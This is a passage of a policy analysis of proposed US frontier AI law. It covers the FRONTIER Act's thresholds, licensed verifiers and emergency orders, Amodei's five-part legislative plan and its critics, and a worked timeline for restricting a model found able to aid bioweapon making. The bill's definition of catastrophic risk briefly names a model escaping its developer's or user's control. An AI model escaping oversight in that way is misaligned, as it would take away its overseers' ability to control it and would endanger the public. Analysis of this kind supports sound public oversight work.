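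The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve the model helping with a weapon, committing a serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or escaping its developer's or user's control.

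The bill would impose the most duties on the largest companies. All developers of models above 10²⁶ operations would have to publish reports on new models and report serious incidents. "Large" developers, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI spending over three years, would also have to publish a framework and undergo an annual audit. "Very large" ones, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in spending, would also have to hire an independent verification organisation (IVO). Counting spending is an improvement on SB 53, whose revenue test can miss a well-funded company with few customers.

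#### Rules and thresholds

The commerce secretary would appoint an under secretary for AI security, who would write rules through notice and comment. The Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* calls this power narrow. Within 180 days of enactment, the under secretary would have to issue three sets of rules:

- minimum requirements for developers' frameworks;
- the licensing and oversight of IVOs;
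- criteria for deciding which changes to a model or framework are big enough to trigger further duties.

The 180-day deadline is very tight. Mark and Scher count 240 days for White House review and public comment alone, and the bill does not exempt the new rules from that review. The sponsors have limited the damage from a missed deadline, however, because several parts of the law would take effect without a rule.

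| Part of the bill | When it would start | What it would wait for |
|---|---|---|
| Emergency orders | On enactment | Nothing |
| Reports on new models | On enactment | Nothing |
| Limits on state laws | On enactment | Nothing |
| Reports of serious incidents | Once the under secretary opens a reporting channel, due within 180 days | The channel |
| Published frameworks and annual audits | One year after enactment | Nothing |
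| IVO assessments | One year after an IVO with capacity first gets a licence | The licensing rules and a licence |

The framework duty thus avoids the cyberattack law's mistake of depending on a later rule, but the IVO duty repeats it. Even if the under secretary met the deadline and licensed an IVO the same day, assessments would not become compulsory for about 18 months. A delay in the licensing rules would push back the whole system, and developers would have little reason to want them finished.

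The bill also has a drafting gap. Trahan's office says that a developer's framework must conform to the minimum requirements in the rules, but the section that creates the framework duty lists its own requirements and does not refer to those rules. A court would probably read the two together, since the rules would otherwise achieve little. Still, a developer facing a fine of up to $1 million a day would have good reason to argue that its framework need not conform to the rules. Adding a sentence to the bill could settle the question.

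The bill's approach to thresholds is harder to defend. The under secretary could raise the thresholds for computation, revenue and spending, but could not lower them. Yet the bill requires the under secretary to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency, which will sometimes justify a lower threshold or a test not based on computation. Unlike the European Commission, the under secretary could not designate a dangerous model that falls below the threshold.

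The restriction prevents an agency from gradually extending its authority to small companies and would make a major questions challenge less likely. But Congress could get much of that protection while still letting the regulator cover smaller models that show a named dangerous capability.

#### Licensed verifiers

An IVO would judge whether a very large developer's safeguards are adequate. The bill defines adequate safeguards as those that make a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. The IVO would report to the under secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. The developer would then have 14 days to describe its response, and the IVO would have seven days after that to judge whether the response was enough. If new information invalidated an earlier favourable finding, the IVO would have seven days to report it.

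The developer would not, however, have to follow the IVO's recommendations. The bill penalises a developer that fails to hire an IVO, denies it access or misrepresents its response, but not one that openly rejects the advice. The developer could also release a model without the IVO's approval, so a late report could not delay the release. Verizon similarly benefited when the FCC missed its forbearance deadline.

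An IVO's finding would have an immediate legal consequence only if the IVO decided that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk. It would then have to refer the matter to the commerce secretary within 72 hours. This keeps the power to stop a model with a public official, as the courts are likely to require, but it could also leave a model on sale for a long time with safeguards that its verifier considered inadequate.

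The developer would choose and pay its IVO, which repeats the arrangement that produced false reports in Gujarat. The bill includes some protection. The under secretary could order another assessment to check an IVO's findings. The under secretary would also have to revoke an IVO's licence if models it had verified turned out to lack adequate safeguards, unless the developer had ignored the IVO's advice. The Government Accountability Office would report each year on IVOs' independence. But the under secretary would not have to order any repeat assessments, and the bill shields IVOs from nearly all lawsuits over catastrophic harm, which removes another reason for them to be careful.

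#### Emergency orders

The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. The process would work as follows:

1. The secretary makes a preliminary decision and gives the developer notice and a chance to fix the problem, unless the danger is too urgent.
2. A provisional order takes effect as soon as the developer receives it, and lasts no more than 45 days.
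3. The developer has 10 days to request a hearing, and the secretary must decide within 30 days of the request. The government has to show adequate evidence for the order.
4. The secretary can issue a final order, with written findings, while the provisional one is still in force. The final order lasts 90 days, and the secretary can renew it on the basis of new findings.
5. The developer can challenge a final order in the federal district court in Washington.

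This part of the bill avoids several earlier failures. The FTC must usually show that a practice is "likely" to cause injury, whereas the secretary could act on a foreseeable and material risk. An order would have to describe the dangerous conduct with reasonable particularity and state the conditions for lifting it, which addresses the vagueness that led the court to vacate the order in *LabMD*. The government would have to go to court to collect a fine, so it would be less exposed to the kind of challenge that succeeded in *Jarkesy*. Express authority from Congress would also answer most objections under the major questions doctrine.

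Developers would gain some protection from improvised controls. No federal official, including the president, could restrict a model on the ground of imminent catastrophic risk except by emergency order. Export controls like those of June 2026 would be unlawful if the government gave that reason for them. A president could try to avoid the limit by citing some other foreign policy reason, and a court would then have to decide what the real reason was.

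The safeguards are weakest at the provisional stage. The secretary would have to tell Congress about every order within three days, but would not have to publish provisional ones. Until a final order followed, courts could review a provisional order only on constitutional grounds. A company out of favour with the White House could therefore lose up to 45 days of sales without a public explanation. Conversely, nobody could make the secretary issue an order, although state attorneys general could ask to receive the IVOs' referrals, which would at least let them know when a warning had gone unanswered.

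#### State laws and the bill's prospects

The bill would bar states from imposing new substantive duties on AI developers concerning disclosure of catastrophic risks, outside audits and incident reports. Trahan's office names SB 53, the RAISE Act and SB 315 as examples of the laws it means. States could still apply general laws, regulate how people use AI, protect children and set rules for their own purchases.

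The discussion draft would have limited state laws for three years, while the bill sets no end date. The limit would also take effect on enactment, a year before developers had to publish federal frameworks. If courts decided that the limit covered SB 53, large developers could spend that year with no duty to publish a framework under state or federal law. Congress could avoid the gap by ending the state duties only when the federal ones begin.

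State attorneys general who opted in could enforce much of the federal law, which would help if federal officials did nothing. But they would depend on federal rules and definitions, and could not create new duties to address a new danger.

The bill has little chance of passing in its present form this year. The House referred it to two committees on 23 July, and nothing more had happened by early September (LegiScan, *FRONTIER Act*, 2026). It will lapse if it has not become law when this Congress ends on 3 January 2027. The Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, said in September that companies were responsible for making AI safe (Saunders, *AIPolitics 29*, 2026). The next Congress is keener on regulation, but Londono (*The New Congress Has a Unique Opportunity*, 2026) notes that a law would still have to survive a presidential veto.

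### Amodei's legislative plan

Anthropic's chief executive has asked for more than the FRONTIER Act would provide. In September, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for slower progress so that safety work could keep up. On 30 November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, set out five elements for a federal law:

- Developers would assess a new frontier model's risks before training it or using it internally, and disclose serious incidents.
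- Government agencies, or outside organisations that they license, would test the models.
- Independent evaluators would work inside each company with roughly the access of an employee.
- A company would have to wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
- The government could block releases, training or internal use that posed an unacceptable risk to the public.

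He would also let states go further in most areas and would keep ordinary liability for harm, according to passages quoted in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

Embedded evaluators resemble the resident inspectors at banks and nuclear plants, and like them would depend on superiors willing to act. The waiting period delegates authority well in one respect, because the statute would set an initial length that a qualified agency could extend. But the agency would also have to decide when a model had "significantly greater capabilities". Computation is a poor proxy for capabilities, and developers would hold most of the other evidence.

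#### Objections

Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project, which forecasts AI progress, supports most of the plan but considers it too weak. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, estimates that a wait of 60 to 90 days would delay full automation of AI research by about two months and automation of nearly all white-collar work by 3.5 to 5 months. These are medians from a model with wide uncertainty, so they are better evidence that the delay would be modest than of its exact length. Lifland wants a pause and an international agreement, arguing that making very advanced AI safe will take many years. Amodei considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

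The plan's critics also disagree about the power to block a model. Amodei wants a clear process that prevents secret and arbitrary decisions. Lifland doubts that anyone can avoid contested judgments while the science of assessing risk is so immature, but would still rather the government made them than the companies. That seems right, and it is a reason to require published findings and quick court review, as the FRONTIER Act does for final orders.

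In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to the source of the September essay's proposal. He notes that Anthropic is winning the race its chief executive wants to slow, and questions whether the industry should regulate itself. The November plan partly addresses this objection by asking for a law with outside testing. But Anthropic would still benefit if the rules froze the current ranking of companies or cost its rivals more. Congress can accept a company's proposal without letting the company write the definitions.

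David Sacks, who called the November plan regulatory capture, had complained in October about a draft bill he attributed to Anthropic. He objected that a threshold of 10²⁵ operations would eventually cover most of Silicon Valley, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). He has a point, because the EU's threshold at that level has already become less selective. The problem is easy to fix by letting the regulator raise the threshold or by exempting small companies.

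The political response is mixed. *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI* (Terry, 2026) reports a chilly reception outside Anthropic. However, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) reports that OpenAI and Google DeepMind asked for strict limits on the same day as Anthropic. Agreement among the three companies makes it harder to dismiss the plan as one company's tactic, though it does not rule out Stigler's worry about established firms.

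Congress would have to put the five elements in order even if it wanted all of them. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) criticised an OpenAI blueprint for presenting a sequence of steps as a list and leaving their prerequisites unstated. Amodei's plan has the same problem. A regulator cannot fairly block a model without reliable tests, and cannot license testers until it knows what a good test looks like. Embedded evaluators and risk reports could start first, because they do not need a finished standard.

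### A worked example: a dangerous capability in a released model

Suppose that on Monday 4 January 2027 an IVO confirms that a model can give serious help to someone making a biological weapon. The developer already sells access to the model over the internet but has not released its weights, and nobody has been hurt. How soon would a law require the developer to fix or withdraw the model?

The answer depends on these assumptions:

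- **Emergency order.** The FRONTIER Act is already in force, and the government has licensed the IVO. The IVO uses its full 72 hours, and the secretary takes another week to issue a provisional order without prior notice.
- **180-day rule.** Congress has given an agency 180 days from the discovery to write a rule. The agency meets the deadline, and the rule takes effect 30 days later. (The actual bill's deadlines run from enactment, and it sets none for a rule prompted by a discovery.)
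- **FTC rule.** The FTC publishes its advance notice on the day of the discovery. The faster estimate is two years, close to the time it took for its recent rules on impersonation and fake reviews. The slower one is 5.57 years, the average Lubbers found for new rules under Magnuson-Moss procedures. Both run to the final rule's publication, so compliance would start slightly later.
- **Consent order.** The FTC investigates and negotiates for 12 months, takes comments for 30 days and makes the order final 30 days later. It took about 16 months from confirming its investigation of Facebook in 2018 to announcing a settlement, so a year is fairly quick.
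- **Existing state law.** The developer's published framework under SB 53 promises to restrict any model with this capability.
- **New state law.** California passes a bill in its 2027 session, and the law takes effect on 1 January 2028, without the special majority needed for an urgent start.
- **Model releases.** OpenAI released GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and introduced GPT-5.6 on 26 June 2026. That is six numbered updates in 323 days, or one about every 54 days, and the example assumes the same pace continues.

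| Route | First enforceable duty | Days after discovery | Updates released meanwhile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Existing promise under SB 53 | 4 January 2027 | 0 | None |
| Emergency order | 14 January 2027 | 10 | None |
| 180-day rule, on time | 2 August 2027 | 210 | About 4 |
| New California law | 1 January 2028 | 362 | About 7 |
| FTC consent order | 4 March 2028 | 425 | About 8 |
| FTC rule, faster estimate | 4 January 2029 | 731 | About 14 |
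| FTC rule, slower estimate | 30 July 2032 | 2,034 | About 38 |

The last column is only a rough guide because the release gap comes from one company and counts minor updates as well as major ones. The gap is consistent with *Trump Signs Executive Order for AI Testing Prior to Frontier*, which describes 90 days as longer than an entire product cycle. A later model may lack the capability, in which case a slow rule would do less harm than the table suggests. But developers more often build on earlier models, so the same danger could return in a stronger form before any rule existed.

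SB 53 comes first in the table on the generous assumption that the developer's framework commits it to restrictions. If the framework promised only to "consider" them, the developer could keep selling the model without breaking any law. The state might not hear about the discovery either, since SB 53's definition of a critical safety incident does not cover a dangerous capability that has caused no harm. The FRONTIER Act's incident reports have the same gap, although a very large developer's IVO would have to report the discovery if it overturned an earlier favourable finding. Adding newly discovered dangerous capabilities to the definition of an incident would close the gap in both laws.

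The emergency order is quick but short-lived. A provisional order served on 14 January would expire on 28 February. If the developer requested a hearing on the last possible day, 24 January, the secretary would have until 23 February to decide and then only five days to issue a final order before the provisional one expired. A final order issued on 28 February could last until 29 May. Repeated renewals could keep the model restricted for longer, but each would need new findings, and the order would not bind a competitor whose model had the same capability.

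The bill does not connect these emergency powers to its rulemaking. The under secretary would have to review the framework rules every year, but would face no deadline for issuing a lasting rule after an emergency order. Congress could set such a deadline and let an interim final rule cover every developer while the agency took comments. That would work much as the 2022 chip controls did, with an expiry date to make the agency reconsider the rule.

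A consent order is the least certain route, because the FTC would first have to find a false safety claim or prove that serious injury was likely. The order would also bind only the developer that agreed to it, so a competitor could wait to see whether the FTC sued it too.

The 180-day row is the most sensitive to delay. If the rule took 2.4 years, the average Public Citizen found for economically significant rules, it would appear at the end of May 2029, after about 16 updates. Even an agency that met its deadline would be too slow for Amodei's waiting period, because only an emergency order or an existing promise would take effect within 90 days. The waiting period could give officials time to find a danger and stop a model, but not to write a new rule about the danger.

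These dates would not help much if the developer had released the model's weights, because an order could not recall copies on other people's computers. For such a model, the important duties are those that apply before release, such as testing. The FRONTIER Act would require a developer to publish its risk assessments by the day it releases a model, but would not guarantee outsiders time to check them before release.

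The federal government could probably move about as fast without the FRONTIER Act by using export controls, as it did in June 2026. But the developer would then get no set expiry date, no right to a hearing within a fixed time and perhaps no public explanation. The Act's hearings, time limits and published findings would make the same power easier to challenge.
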